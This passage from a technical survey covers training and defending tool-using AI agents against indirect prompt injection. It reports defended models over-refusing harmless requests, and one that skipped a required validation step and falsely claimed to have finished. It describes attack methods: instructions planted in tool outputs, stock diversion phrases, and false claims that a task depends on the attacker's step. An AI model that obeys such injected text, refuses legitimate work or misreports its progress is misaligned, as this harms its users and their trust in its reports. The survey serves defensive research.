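| None | Turn off severe-weather alerts and set the unit for pressure | 195 |

An agent trained on this set would get a lot of practice copying information from one app to another, but almost none with the kind of dependency that runs from the conference form to the inbox.

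### Filling in rare structures

*Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in 34,772 candidate trajectories that had already passed its checks. In 40.9% of them, the model would learn from at most two decisions. Only 10.0% included such a decision after a genuine error, so recovery steps are rare even in data filtered for quality.

Hu and colleagues deal with this by counting. They describe each trajectory by its path, an ordered list of what the agent has to do. In a customer-service case, the agent looks up an account, gets an error, asks for clarification, tries again, reads the orders, asks for confirmation, cancels some orders and updates another. If $n_S(p)$ is the number of selected trajectories with path $p$, and $d$ is the target number, the shortfall is

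$$\delta(p; S) = \max(0,\; d - n_S(p))$$

The target is one trajectory per path for the smallest model and eight for the largest. A generator writes new tasks for paths that fall short, and a teacher model carries them out. For a recovery path, the generator designs the task so that a tool actually rejects a call and the agent can discover what to do next. A new trajectory counts towards its path only if the intended dependencies appear in the log of what happened, not just in the plan.

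Random selection would often lose the rare paths. Picking $B$ of $N$ trajectories at random has a $1 - B/N$ chance of missing a path that occurs only once. For 11,600 out of 34,772, that chance is about two in three.

Hu and colleagues also limit which actions the model learns to imitate. The model sees a failed call and its error message, but learns only from the recovery that follows. It learns from a tool call only if identifiers such as order numbers appeared earlier in text the agent could see, because otherwise it would learn to make them up. This rule would not exclude a call that uses an injected account number, because the agent has seen that number too. Separate checks on the task's outcome and required steps might exclude the call, but only if the task specifies who should receive the money.

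Training on this data raised the average score on three tool-use benchmarks by 16.9 to 29.8 percentage points, depending on model size. *AgentOmnia* reports a rise from 22.86% to 41.69% on four benchmarks. Both results reflect a whole training recipe, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain comes from dependencies.

### Linked and unlinked tasks compared

He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of dependencies. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on single-goal tasks, such as reading a meeting's remarks or creating a note. They ran the model eight times on each task and counted the task as reliable if the model succeeded at least six times. They then tested the model on 253 multi-goal tasks made up entirely of single-goal tasks it did reliably.

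The model succeeded in 71.3% of these runs, so its ability to do the parts often carried over to the whole task. But on 42 tasks it succeeded at most twice in eight runs, even though it could do every part separately.

They then trained the model further on 200 multi-goal trajectories that shared no parts with the 253 test tasks. They did this with two versions of the same 200 tasks. In the linked version, the agent might read a meeting's remarks and use them as the body of a new note. In the independent version, it had to report the remarks and separately create a note whose body was given in the request. Both versions used the same apps and the same kinds of goal.

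| Training | Success on the 42 hard tasks | Success on the other 211 |
|---|---|---|
| Single goals only | 9.2% | 83.7% |
| Plus 200 tasks with independent goals | 40.8% | 88.9% |
| Plus 200 tasks with linked goals | 60.1% | 92.1% |

Most of the improvement on the hard tasks, 31.6 points, comes from practice at pursuing several goals in one task. The links add another 19.3 points.

Linking the goals seems to have helped the agent act on the right object, carry values across, and move on to the next goal, but not to have further reduced skipped goals. Runs in which it skipped a goal fell from 60 to 12 with independent goals and 13 with linked ones. Runs in which it acted on the wrong object fell from 75 to 60 with independent goals, but to 30 with linked ones. Errors in carrying a value across fell from 38 to 33 with independent goals and 20 with linked ones, and runs in which the agent finished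 one goal but never reached the next fell from 126 to 86 and 69, respectively.

Some of the rise from 9.2% may be due to chance. He and colleagues picked the 42 tasks because the model had done badly on them, and a model that scores low partly by chance will tend to score higher on the next set of runs, whatever its training. This doesn't explain the 19.3-point gap between the two versions, because both faced the same 42 tasks. A bigger limitation is that the linked training tasks resemble the test tasks more closely than the independent ones do, with the same kinds of link in the same simulator, so it isn't surprising that training on them helped more. The experiment also didn't test whether the agent would skip an instruction with no link to its task, because none was included.

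In another experiment, He and colleagues compared their program-built tasks with ones that a language model wrote directly from the apps' code. After training on 600 trajectories, the model scored 38.0% with the program-built tasks and 29.2% with the directly written ones. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the program-built tasks, since about 15% of the directly written ones repeated an earlier task with a different object. This is evidence that building tasks from a graph helps, but not that the links themselves do, because both sets contained multi-goal tasks.

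The mix of tasks also mattered. Training on 600 single-goal trajectories gave 33.5% and training on 600 multi-goal ones gave 33.8%, while an even split gave 38.0%.

### Planning the graph at run time

In all of these pipelines, the graph exists before the agent starts work, and the agent never sees it. A graph can also serve as a defence if the agent writes it and then has to follow it. *IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a graph to defend against indirect prompt injection. The method involves no training and extends the AgentDojo experiment in which the agent chose its tools before reading any untrusted text.

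The agent reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then draws a graph of all the calls it expects to make. If an argument depends on an earlier result, the agent marks it as unknown and draws an arrow from the call that should supply it. The system then works through the graph in order, and the agent fills in each unknown argument from the outputs it has received. The system does not carry out calls missing from the graph if they would change anything, so an email that tells the agent to send money has no effect if the graph contains no payment.

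An and colleagues let the agent add calls that only read information, because a completely fixed plan would be too rigid. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. The agent can't know in advance how many channels it will have to read, but it can add calls to read them once it has seen the list.

The method also has to handle attacks that use a tool already in the plan. For example, if the user wants to make a payment, an attacker only has to change the recipient. So when the agent fills in the payment, it is prompted to put any new instruction it has found into a separate call. The system doesn't carry out this call but reports that it succeeded, and the agent returns to the user's payment as though it had dealt with the attacker's request.

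With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, the defence reduced the average success rate of four static attacks from 13.16% to 0.69%. Utility under attack rose from 54.30% to 58.77%, and benign utility fell only from 68.04% to 67.01%. The defence roughly doubled the number of tokens and the time per task. It also needs a model that plans well. Benign utility was 35.05% when the small model Qwen2.5-7B did both the planning and the work, and 51.55% when OpenAI's o4-mini did the planning.

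Against the strongest of the four attacks, a fixed plan without extra reading or simulated calls had an attack success rate of 3.18% and a benign utility of 52.58%. Allowing extra reading raised these to 4.77% and 64.95%. Adding simulated calls as well lowered the attack success rate to 0.64% and raised benign utility to 69.07%.

An and colleagues attribute the rise in attacks from extra reading to harmless events, such as visits to a website the attacker had named. This seems too generous, because a web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. The defence also doesn't cover attacks that change only what the agent tells the user.

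The agent can't take an action if it learns only after starting that the action is needed. An and colleagues accept this restriction deliberately. If a user asks the agent to read her to-do list and pay the bills on it, their system won't add the payments, and they advise users not to give such open-ended instructions. They attribute a slightly lower score on AgentDojo's office tasks to this restriction.

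The conference registration has the same problem. The agent plans to submit the form and create a calendar entry. When it finds a mention of a code on the site, IPIGuard lets it search the inbox and open the email, because these calls only read data. But entering the code changes the registration, and the plan doesn't include that call, so IPIGuard blocks it and the agent can't complete the registration. The plan could have included the call only if the planner had expected a code.

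## Adding misaligned instructions to training data and choosing the response to reward

Unlike IPIGUARD, training lets the model decide what to do after it reads the tool outputs, so the model needs examples of what to ignore. Researchers make these examples by taking a clean task and inserting into one of its tool outputs an instruction that does not serve the task. They then train the agent on the response it should give. They differ on which instruction to insert and which response to train.

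### OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy

The approach goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. The training used opposite methods for aligned and misaligned instructions.

The method for aligned instructions is called context synthesis. A language model writes a compound request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and splits it into smaller instructions: "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "make it 20 lines long". These instructions then go into messages of different rank. GPT-3.5 Turbo learns to respond as it would if the whole request were in the system message.

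The method for misaligned instructions, context ignorance, trains the model to respond as if it had never seen the instruction, or to refuse when it cannot proceed. Wallace and colleagues also count instructions as misaligned if they are merely unrelated to the model's task, such as a physics question put to a bot that sells cars. The notice about the profile picture is misaligned by that standard, as it is under Task Shield.

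Wallace and colleagues used only context ignorance for tool outputs. They took existing examples of web browsing, had an attacker model insert instructions into the search results, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the original answer. They assumed that every instruction found while browsing or using a tool was misaligned. Their definition allows for aligned ones, such as a link that tells the reader to click for a basketball score, but the training data for tool outputs left these out. An agent that learned to ignore every instruction in tool outputs would read the organisers' message about the code without acting on it.

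The training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests. It also helped against injections from tools other than browsers, which were deliberately left out of the training data. But it also made the model refuse more harmless questions about its system message and more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

OpenAI's later work has surpassed these results. In March 2026 OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a new training set that Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tested on GPT-5-Mini. In July it followed with an attacker model, GPT-Red, which it used to train GPT-5.6. Wallace (2026), in *GPT-Red*, calls GPT-5.6 the OpenAI model most robust to prompt injections up to then. Most of the later methods still use the idea of answering as if the injection were absent.

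### Making an injected version

The inserted instruction can be harmful or merely irrelevant. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) borrows an ordinary instruction from another example in the same dataset. If the task is to give a recipe for a dish named in the data, the inserted instruction might be to explain the origins of yoga. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 38 malicious tasks written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 285 user requests from other tasks. In the conference example, the malicious tasks resemble the stranger's comment and the borrowed requests resemble the notice about the picture.

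Wang and colleagues add the borrowed requests so that the inserted text isn't always overtly malicious, but these requests are probably a small part of the data. The published counts fit a design in which each user task appears once with each of the seven to nine malicious tasks for its platform, and in only two other versions. If that is the design, borrowed requests account for at most two in nine versions.

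Whoever makes the training data also chooses where the instruction goes. Wang and colleagues give each tool output an even chance of receiving one at a random position, and 38% of the tool outputs in their final data contain an injection. Chen and colleagues place instructions only at the beginning or end.

The wording of the inserted instructions is harder to choose. Wang and colleagues start each one with one of 750 phrases of the kind attackers use to divert an agent from its task. The variety stops the model from memorising a single phrase. But if all the misaligned instructions have such an opening and the aligned ones don't, the model can score well by spotting the opening, without checking whether the instruction serves the task. AlignSentinel's benchmark had a similar weakness, since a detector without access to the user's request did well on it. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem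 by adding no such phrase to 90% of their inserted instructions. Someone building data from the conference task could also make a few of the aligned instructions sound urgent, since the organisers might well say that the code expires in ten minutes.

For an agent, it also matters whether its tools could carry out the instruction. If the stranger's comment asks for an email and the agent can't send one, the agent won't comply whatever it has learned, so the example teaches it little. Wang and colleagues therefore show Claude the list of available tools and require it to return each malicious instruction with the exact tool call the attacker wants.

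Finally, whoever makes the training data has to know that the correct answer is still correct after the injection is added. Chen and colleagues generate the answer from each example before adding the injection to it. Wang and colleagues start with expert trajectories and keep the expert's actions, reasoning that an injection does not change what the user wants.

This is usually right, but it can fail. A request borrowed from another task might happen to help with this one. Text inserted into a file name could make the name unusable. And if the user had asked for a summary of the comments on the conference page, a summary that left out the stranger's comment would be incomplete.

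For tasks such as translation, Wallace and colleagues got their target answers from a model explicitly told to treat any instructions as text. They then used a GPT-4 grader to remove examples in which the injection had still worked. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses instructions that a program can carry out, such as operations on a piece of text, so it needs no grader. It runs the code for each of two conflicting instructions to get one response to prefer and one to reject. The method covers conflicts between system and user messages, but not tool outputs.

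When a task is built from a dependency graph, its maker can confirm that no arrow leads from the inserted instruction to a required step. The maker can then run the reference calls on the injected version and see whether the final state matches that of the clean version.

### Refuse, ignore, or warn the user

An agent that has spotted the stranger's comment can respond in at least three ways.

| Response | What the agent does | What the user loses |
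|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Stops and says that it can't continue | Her registration, which any commenter can now block |
| Ignore and carry on | Enters the code, adds the date and reports that it has finished | The chance to learn that someone tried to get her mail |
| Ignore and warn | Does the same, and mentions the comment in its final message | A little time, and more if the agent also warns her about the picture |

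Wallace and colleagues train the model to refuse mainly when the user is the attacker, such as someone trying to extract the system message. For injections in web pages, they train it to ignore the instruction and continue the task. Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Dhouib and colleagues train the same response. *RAISED*, the paper by Dhouib and colleagues, trains the model to match the probabilities it would give on the same input without the injection.

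None of these methods trains the agent to warn the user. A practical reason is that the maker can reuse the final answer from the clean version only if the agent doesn't mention the injection. The maker would have to write warnings separately and decide which instructions deserve one. The agent would also need to describe the attack without repeating text that could mislead another agent reading the message.

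Wang and colleagues come closest to training an agent that warns the user, because their agent identifies the injection in its reasoning before it acts. But the final answer in their published example doesn't mention the injection. One rejected response in that example asks the user whether to follow the injected instruction, and the reasoning treats this as a mistake because asking presents it as legitimate. That is a fair objection to asking permission, but it doesn't apply to warning the user.

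It could also cause trouble in other cases. For example, an agent should ask the user before giving the conference site her contacts, but a model that has learned to treat such questions as mistakes might not ask.

### The SecAlign loss

SecAlign, an earlier method by several of the same researchers as *Meta-SecAlign*, trains the model to ignore the injection through preference pairs. Each pair has the same input $x$, which contains a trusted instruction and some data with another instruction inserted. The preferred response $y_w$ answers the trusted instruction, and the rejected response $y_l$ answers the inserted one. To write the DPO loss compactly, let

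$$r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_w) - \log r(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to input $x$, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from before training. The fraction $r(y)$ shows how much more or less likely a response has become. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, determines how quickly the loss levels off as the gap between $r(y)$ for the two responses grows. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

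Suppose the trusted instruction asks for an omelette recipe and the inserted one asks about yoga. In this example, with invented numbers, the starting model gives the recipe with probability 0.2 and the yoga answer with probability 0.4. Before training, both fractions are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$.

Now suppose some training raises the probability of the recipe to 0.4 and lowers that of the yoga answer to 0.1. The fractions become 2 and 0.25, so

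$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times (0.693 + 1.386)\big) = -\log \sigma(0.208) \approx 0.595$$

Real responses contain many tokens and have far smaller probabilities, but only the fractions matter. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, it falls even if both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's term decreases more.

The formula does not refer to the user's task. The model must therefore learn which instructions to ignore from the pairs alone, and it could learn to rely on any regular difference between trusted and inserted instructions.

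### The position shortcut

SecAlign always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it came from the user. In AgentDojo, the system message contains several instructions and the user's request comes after them. When a user asked a SecAlign-style model to read a notice from her landlord and adjust her rent payment, the model returned an empty message.

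Meta-SecAlign fixes this by varying where the instruction is inserted. It comes at the end of the data in 45% of the examples and at the beginning in another 45%. The remaining 10% imitate a finished reply followed by a new request, which only makes sense at the end.

SecAlign took its responses from a dataset whose answers came from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model. Meta-SecAlign instead generates them with the model to be trained, before training begins. The model's answer to the clean input becomes the preferred response, and its answer to the inserted instruction alone becomes the rejected one. The model doesn't need to be able to resist inserted instructions at this stage, because the two instructions never appear together in its input.

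Chen and colleagues tested both changes on Llama-3.3-70B, with these results on AgentDojo:

| Who wrote the responses | Position of the injection | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 59.8% | 43.4% | 14.7% |
| The model itself | End only | 15.5% | 14.9% | 0% |
| The model itself | Beginning or end | 84.5% | 79.5% | 1.9% |
| text-davinci-003 | Beginning or end | 15.5% | 10.8% | 0% |
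| GPT-5 | Beginning or end | 57.7% | 56.9% | 7.7% |

The two trained versions with an ASR of 0% completed hardly any tasks. One of them, the original SecAlign recipe with the old responses and a fixed position, completed only 6.2% of the unattacked tasks.

More surprisingly, GPT-5's responses gave worse results than the model's own. Chen and colleagues suggest that when another model writes the responses, the model being trained partly learns to imitate that model's style. With responses in its own style, it has less to learn besides which instruction to answer.

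The training set has 19,157 pairs from Cleaned-Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers with no tools, trajectories or chains of dependent steps. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on it took seven hours on eight GPUs. Chen and colleagues applied the recipe to five models in all. The other three they tested on AgentDojo did not gain utility, but they lost little:

| Model | Benign utility, before → after | ASR, before → after |
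|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% → 42.3% | 3.4% → 0.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% → 87.6% | 26.7% → 2.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 56.7% → 54.6% | 4.9% → 1.2% |

The large rise in utility is therefore specific to Llama-3.3-70B. After training, that model was less likely to fail to produce a usable tool call or to repeat its calls in a loop, but Chen and colleagues don't know why. All the AgentDojo runs, including those without training, also repeat the user's request after the tool output, which is itself a defence. Chen and colleagues report that results without this repetition support the same conclusion.

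Results on other agent benchmarks are similar. On InjecAgent, a set of about 1,000 short tool-use cases, Llama-3.3-70B's ASR fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. On WASP, which tests agents that navigate websites, the share of attacks that diverted the agent at any point fell from 20.2% to 1.2%. Benign utility on WASP fell from 62.2% to 59.5%, a difference of one task out of the 37 without attacks.

Training on recipes and trivia thus protects agents that use tools. It seems to do so by teaching the model to ignore instructions from a particular channel. Chen and colleagues put untrusted text in a separate "input" role, and their training data teaches the model to ignore every instruction inserted there. This needn't stop the model from working with the text in other ways. When asked to rewrite sentences that contained commands without carrying them out, the trained model succeeded 78.9% of the time,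 compared with 19.8% for the untrained one. But it was not trained to follow an instruction in that role when the user's task requires it. The benchmarks provide little evidence of whether it can, since they contain few aligned instructions.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks still work against the method, and they haven't tested injections spread over several tool outputs.

### Learning from the agent's own failures

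Wang and colleagues object that general question-and-answer data gives the model no experience of working through a task with tools. They started instead with expert trajectories from Toucan, a large collection of recorded tool use. They chose 402 user tasks that need several tool calls, on five platforms including hotel booking, email and the Windows command line. Adding injections to these produced 3,698 trajectories with 22,339 agent steps.

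At each step, the model about to be trained proposes three actions, some of which follow the injection. Claude then sees the conversation so far, the injection, the expert's action and the model's proposals, and writes three short paragraphs of reasoning. The first states what the user wants, the second identifies the injection and explains why it is malicious, and the third explains why the expert's action is better than the model's proposals and what the bad proposals would have led to.

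The model then learns by supervised fine-tuning to write the reasoning and take the expert's action. If $H_i$ is the trajectory up to step $i$, $C_i$ the reasoning, $a_i$ the expert's action and $p$ the probability under the model in training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\log p(C_i \mid H_i) + \log p(a_i \mid H_i, C_i)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to produce the reasoning, and the second trains it to choose the right action given that reasoning. At inference time, the agent isn't told where the injection is, so it has to find the injection from the trajectory alone.

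In the published example, a user asks the agent to save an article and check that it is in her list of downloads. The returned list contains an inserted instruction to create a folder in a sensitive system directory. One of the model's proposals creates the folder, one asks the user whether to create it, and one tells her that it still has to be dealt with. The expert reports only that the article was saved.

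On AgentDojo the training brought ASR down to about 1% for all three models:

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27.8% | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 23.7% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-reflection | 37.1% | 29.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 57.7% | 50.6% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, self-reflection | 50.5% | 49.2% | 0.8% |
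| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 60.8% | 50.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-reflection | 51.5% | 46.7% | 1.1% |

Llama improved at its tasks, perhaps because it was weak to begin with and learned from the expert trajectories. Both Qwen models got worse at unattacked tasks, by seven and nine points. Wang and colleagues summarise each model with a score that adds utility under attack to the share of attacks it resisted. The score leaves out performance on unattacked tasks, so both Qwen models appear to improve.

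The best evidence for the reasoning comes from comparing versions of Qwen3-8B trained on the same attacked trajectories. Wang and colleagues tested each version on 100 InjecAgent cases, using an adaptive attacker trained separately against that version.

| What Qwen3-8B learned from | ASR after the attacker's training |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 59.5% |
| Expert actions only | 60.0% |
| Expert actions, with reasoning about the goal and the injection | 65.0% |
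| The same, with an analysis of the model's own proposals | 17.0% |

Training the model to copy an expert who ignores injections did not protect it against this attacker, and neither did training it to point out the injection. The model resisted the attacker only when it also learned why its own proposals were wrong. It isn't clear whether the mistakes have to be the model's own, because the comparison doesn't include an analysis of another model's mistakes.

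The protection also depends on the agent writing out its reasoning. When Wang and colleagues turned the reasoning off, the trained Qwen3-8B's ASR on AgentDojo rose from 1.05% to 14.33%, close to the untrained model's. The Qwen models also get a prompt that reminds them to look for injections, but the prompt explains little of the improvement, since it lowered the untrained Qwen3-8B's ASR only to 14.75%.

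As in Meta-SecAlign, the agent should ignore all the inserted instructions. Some expert trajectories may contain a tool output with an instruction that the expert follows, but the design does not ensure this.

### Rewarding what a program can check

IH-Challenge uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways this can go wrong. The model may fail because the task is too hard, not because it obeyed the wrong instruction. A language model acting as judge may make mistakes. The model being trained may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing everything.

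Guo and colleagues therefore keep the tasks very simple. Each has an instruction from a trusted role, such as to answer only in valid JSON or never to reveal a PIN, and a gap for a less trusted message meant to make the model break that instruction. A short Python program checks whether the response obeys the trusted instruction without using the message in the gap, so the same check works for any attack. Guo and colleagues test each program on responses that should pass and ones that should fail, then review it by hand.

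They have good reason to avoid using language models as judges. In one of their examples, the model was told in the system message to label a comment in lower case, and in a less trusted message to use a capital letter. The model correctly answered in lower case, but the judge marked the attack as successful.

The tasks come in four groups. Some have one constraint, some combine two to six, and some require the model to extract information in a strict format. The fourth group contains harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. During training, an attacker model writes new messages against the current version of the model, so the attacks stay difficult as the model improves. Guo and colleagues mix in some ordinary tasks to preserve the model's other abilities.

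Training GPT-5-Mini in this way raised its average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal set of static prompt injections against agents, the share it resisted rose from 44% to 100%. The gain on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, was much smaller, from 88% to 91%.

The published training tasks put the attack in a user message, so the improvement on tool outputs seems to be transfer, as it was for Meta-SecAlign. That makes the internal result impressive, but outsiders can't inspect the test, and because the model passes every case in its static set, the test can no longer measure how much room for improvement remains.

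Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed. In conversation, though, the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66% after training, and a measure of how well users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues call these slight regressions.

Comparing training sets on robustness alone can favour the worse one. When the tasks that penalise refusal were left out, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests properly fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

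The rule behind IH-Challenge differs from the 2024 one in a way that affects tool outputs. Each role's instructions define a set of acceptable responses. Starting from the most trusted role, the model narrows the set it has so far, $\mathcal{B}_{i-1}$, to the responses that the next role's instructions $\mathcal{C}_i$ also allow:

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

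A less trusted instruction therefore counts as aligned unless it conflicts with a more trusted one. This rule accepts the organisers' message about the code, which improves on treating every instruction in a tool output as misaligned. But read literally, the rule, like AlignSentinel's definition, also accepts the notice about the picture and even the stranger's comment, because neither conflicts with the registration.

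OpenAI says separately that the model should ignore malicious instructions in tool outputs. This covers the stranger's comment but not the harmless notice about the picture. The training tasks don't settle how the model should treat that notice either. Their less trusted messages contain either an attempt to break a rule or a harmless request that the model should grant, and in the published examples both kinds come from the user.

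## The argument that dependent tasks teach relevance

Most of the training data described so far puts many instructions to ignore into tool outputs, or into the place where tool outputs go, and hardly any to follow. A model can do well on such data without working out whether an instruction serves the task. Dependent tasks are supposed to take this easy option away. Dhouib and colleagues make part of this case for RAISED, but the whole argument needs five premises:

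1. Whether an instruction is misaligned depends on its relation to the user's task.
2. If no training task needs an instruction from a tool output, a model can fit the data perfectly by never acting on such instructions.
3. Tasks with varied dependencies make that rule fail in training, along with rules about an instruction's position or wording.
4. A model that fits such data learns to check whether an instruction is relevant, and applies the check to new tasks and attacks.
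5. The data teaches the model nothing else of consequence.

Whether an instruction is misaligned clearly depends on the task. The notice about the profile picture is misaligned when the user wants to register for a conference, but would be aligned if she had asked the agent to complete her profile. The claim that relevance is the only relation that matters is more debatable.

### Which rules fit the data

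Suppose a training set contains only these four invented examples. Each instruction is urgently worded and comes at the end of a tool output, and the correct response is to ignore it.

| User's request | Instruction in the tool output |
|---|---|
| Summarise a news article | Email the summary to a stranger |
| Check an account balance | Pay a fee to an unknown company |
| Find a free meeting room | Send the office calendar to an outside address |
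| List this week's unread emails | Forward them to a competitor |

The conference registration is a fifth example. The organisers' email ends with an urgent instruction to enter the code before it expires, and this time the agent must obey.

| Rule the model might learn | Fits the first four? | Fits all five? |
|---|---|---|
| Never act on an instruction in a tool output | Yes | No |
| Ignore an instruction that comes last | Yes | No |
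| Ignore an instruction with urgent wording | Yes | No |
| Ignore an instruction to send something to someone the user didn't name | Yes | Yes |
| Ignore an instruction the task doesn't need | Yes | Yes |

One dependent task eliminates three rules but leaves two, and only one of those is about relevance. The notice about the profile picture would distinguish the two, because changing a picture sends nothing to anyone, yet the agent should still ignore the notice. A model could also keep the rule against acting on tool outputs and add an exception for codes, so the dependencies have to vary.

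Dependent tasks also have to be common enough in the training data. Training reduces average error, so a model can keep a rule that sometimes fails. If one example in a hundred requires acting on an instruction from a tool output, a model that never acts on such instructions is still right 99% of the time.

SecAlign's models ignored whatever came last, which is direct evidence that models learn rules about position. The evidence that they learn never to act on tool outputs is more anecdotal. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a password change and tells the agent to finish without her. The undefended model retrieves a verification code through its tools and completes the change, but after defensive training the model stops and asks her for the code. In another example, a payroll tool reports that someone must validate the timesheets first, and a defended model skips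 this step and claims to have finished. These failures look like the predicted shortcut, but they are selected cases and don't show how often it occurs.

A model also doesn't necessarily learn every rule that fits its training data. Dhouib and colleagues used several training objectives to train Gemma on the same function-calling trajectories, with unrelated instructions inserted. On AgentDyn, where some tasks need instructions from third parties, benign utility was 61.7% before training, 17.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 55.5% after self-distillation. The rule against acting on tool outputs presumably fitted the data equally well in both cases. Some of the damage from supervised fine-tuning may come from imitating another source's answers, but the comparison shows that the choice of tasks isn't the only thing that matters.

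RAISED deliberately words some of the guidance needed for its tasks to resemble an injection. This should stop a model from relying on phrasing alone, although Dhouib and colleagues' ablations don't isolate the effect of this wording.

### The missing experiment

A controlled test of the argument would train two models on tasks that differ only in their dependencies, with the same injections in the same places. It would then compare the models' attack success rates and utility on new tasks. None of the studies described so far does this. The comparison of linked and independent goals by He and colleagues varies the dependencies but contains no injections.

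The closest experiment on the defence side is an ablation of RAISED. Dhouib and colleagues switched off the patterns that steer their generator towards tasks such as those that need guidance from a tool output, and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Benign utility fell from 83.5% to 80.8% on AgentDojo and from 60.0% to 56.7% on AgentDyn. They don't report the attack success rate for this version, so the ablation provides no evidence about resistance.

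The ablation also does not isolate the effect of task dependencies. The generator apparently still aimed for several dependent calls per task, so the ablation mostly removed guidance in tool outputs and left many dependencies in place. The injections presumably changed too, because the generator writes them for each new scenario.

Their comparison of data sources suggests that the choice of source had little effect on resistance under self-distillation. Gemma's attack success rate on AgentDojo was 1.1% after training on the existing function-calling trajectories and 1.0% after training on the steered, self-generated ones. On AgentDyn, the rates were 2.1% and 1.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Without training, the rates were 39.5% on AgentDojo and 53.4% on AgentDyn.

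So Gemma learned to resist static attacks about equally well from either source, and the steered tasks mainly helped it keep doing its assigned tasks. This benefit is useful but narrower than the argument implies. Harder attacks might still reveal a difference in resistance, since the attack success rates here are too close to zero to show much of one.

### Does the model learn to check relevance?

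There is some evidence from outside security that training on logical structure carries over to other tasks. To make models better at following complicated instructions, *LSRIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) trains them on instructions that combine requirements that apply together, in sequence or only under some condition. The conditional instructions slightly resemble the agent's problem, because the model sees instructions for two cases and must not follow the set whose condition isn't met.

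The reward reflects these relations. Only the branch that applies counts towards the score, and in a sequence a failure reduces the credit for later steps. If $a_j$ is the score for step $j$ of $m$, and $f_j$ is the number of earlier steps that the model failed, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda^{f_j} a_j$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a model fails the first of three steps and gets the other two right. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it scores $(0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 \approx 0.33$, whereas a plain average would give it 0.67.

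Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the logically structured data:

| Training | Instruction following (IFEval) | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 3.7 |
| Without logically structured data | 69.1 | 7.7 |
| Full method | 71.5 | 14.3 |

The structure accounts for about a quarter of the gain in instruction following, but more than half of the gain on the puzzles, which the model was not trained on. This makes it more plausible that a model could learn something general from dependencies. However, the experiments don't test whether the model would check the relevance of an outsider's instruction, because all the instructions come from the user and none is hostile.

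A model trained against injections could learn a cue that usually accompanies relevance rather than relevance itself. In RAISED, the model that writes the injections sees the tool output but not the user's request, so it can make them fit the setting but can't tailor them to the request. The trained model could therefore do well by ignoring instructions that have no obvious connection to the request, but this strategy would fail if an attacker supplied a connection.

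### False claims that a step is required

An attacker who can guess the agent's task can claim that the task depends on the step he wants. If the task is to complete a registration, for example, the attacker might write that it will remain incomplete until the agent forwards the user's mail. If the agent believes this claim, the attacker's instruction will pass a relevance check.

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks of this kind on AgentDojo. One imitates a dependency on a change of state by presenting the attacker's goal as a condition for getting the information the user wants. The other imitates a dependency on a recovery step by presenting the goal as the way to fix an invented error. Gemini 3 Pro designed both attacks after being given cases where AgentDojo's standard attack had failed.

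| Model | Standard attack, no defence | The two false claims, no defence | The two false claims, with CausalArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% | 12.0% and 7.1% | 0.4% and 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.3% | 3.4% and 19.0% | 0.1% and 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% | 5.7% and 8.9% | 0.1% and 0% |

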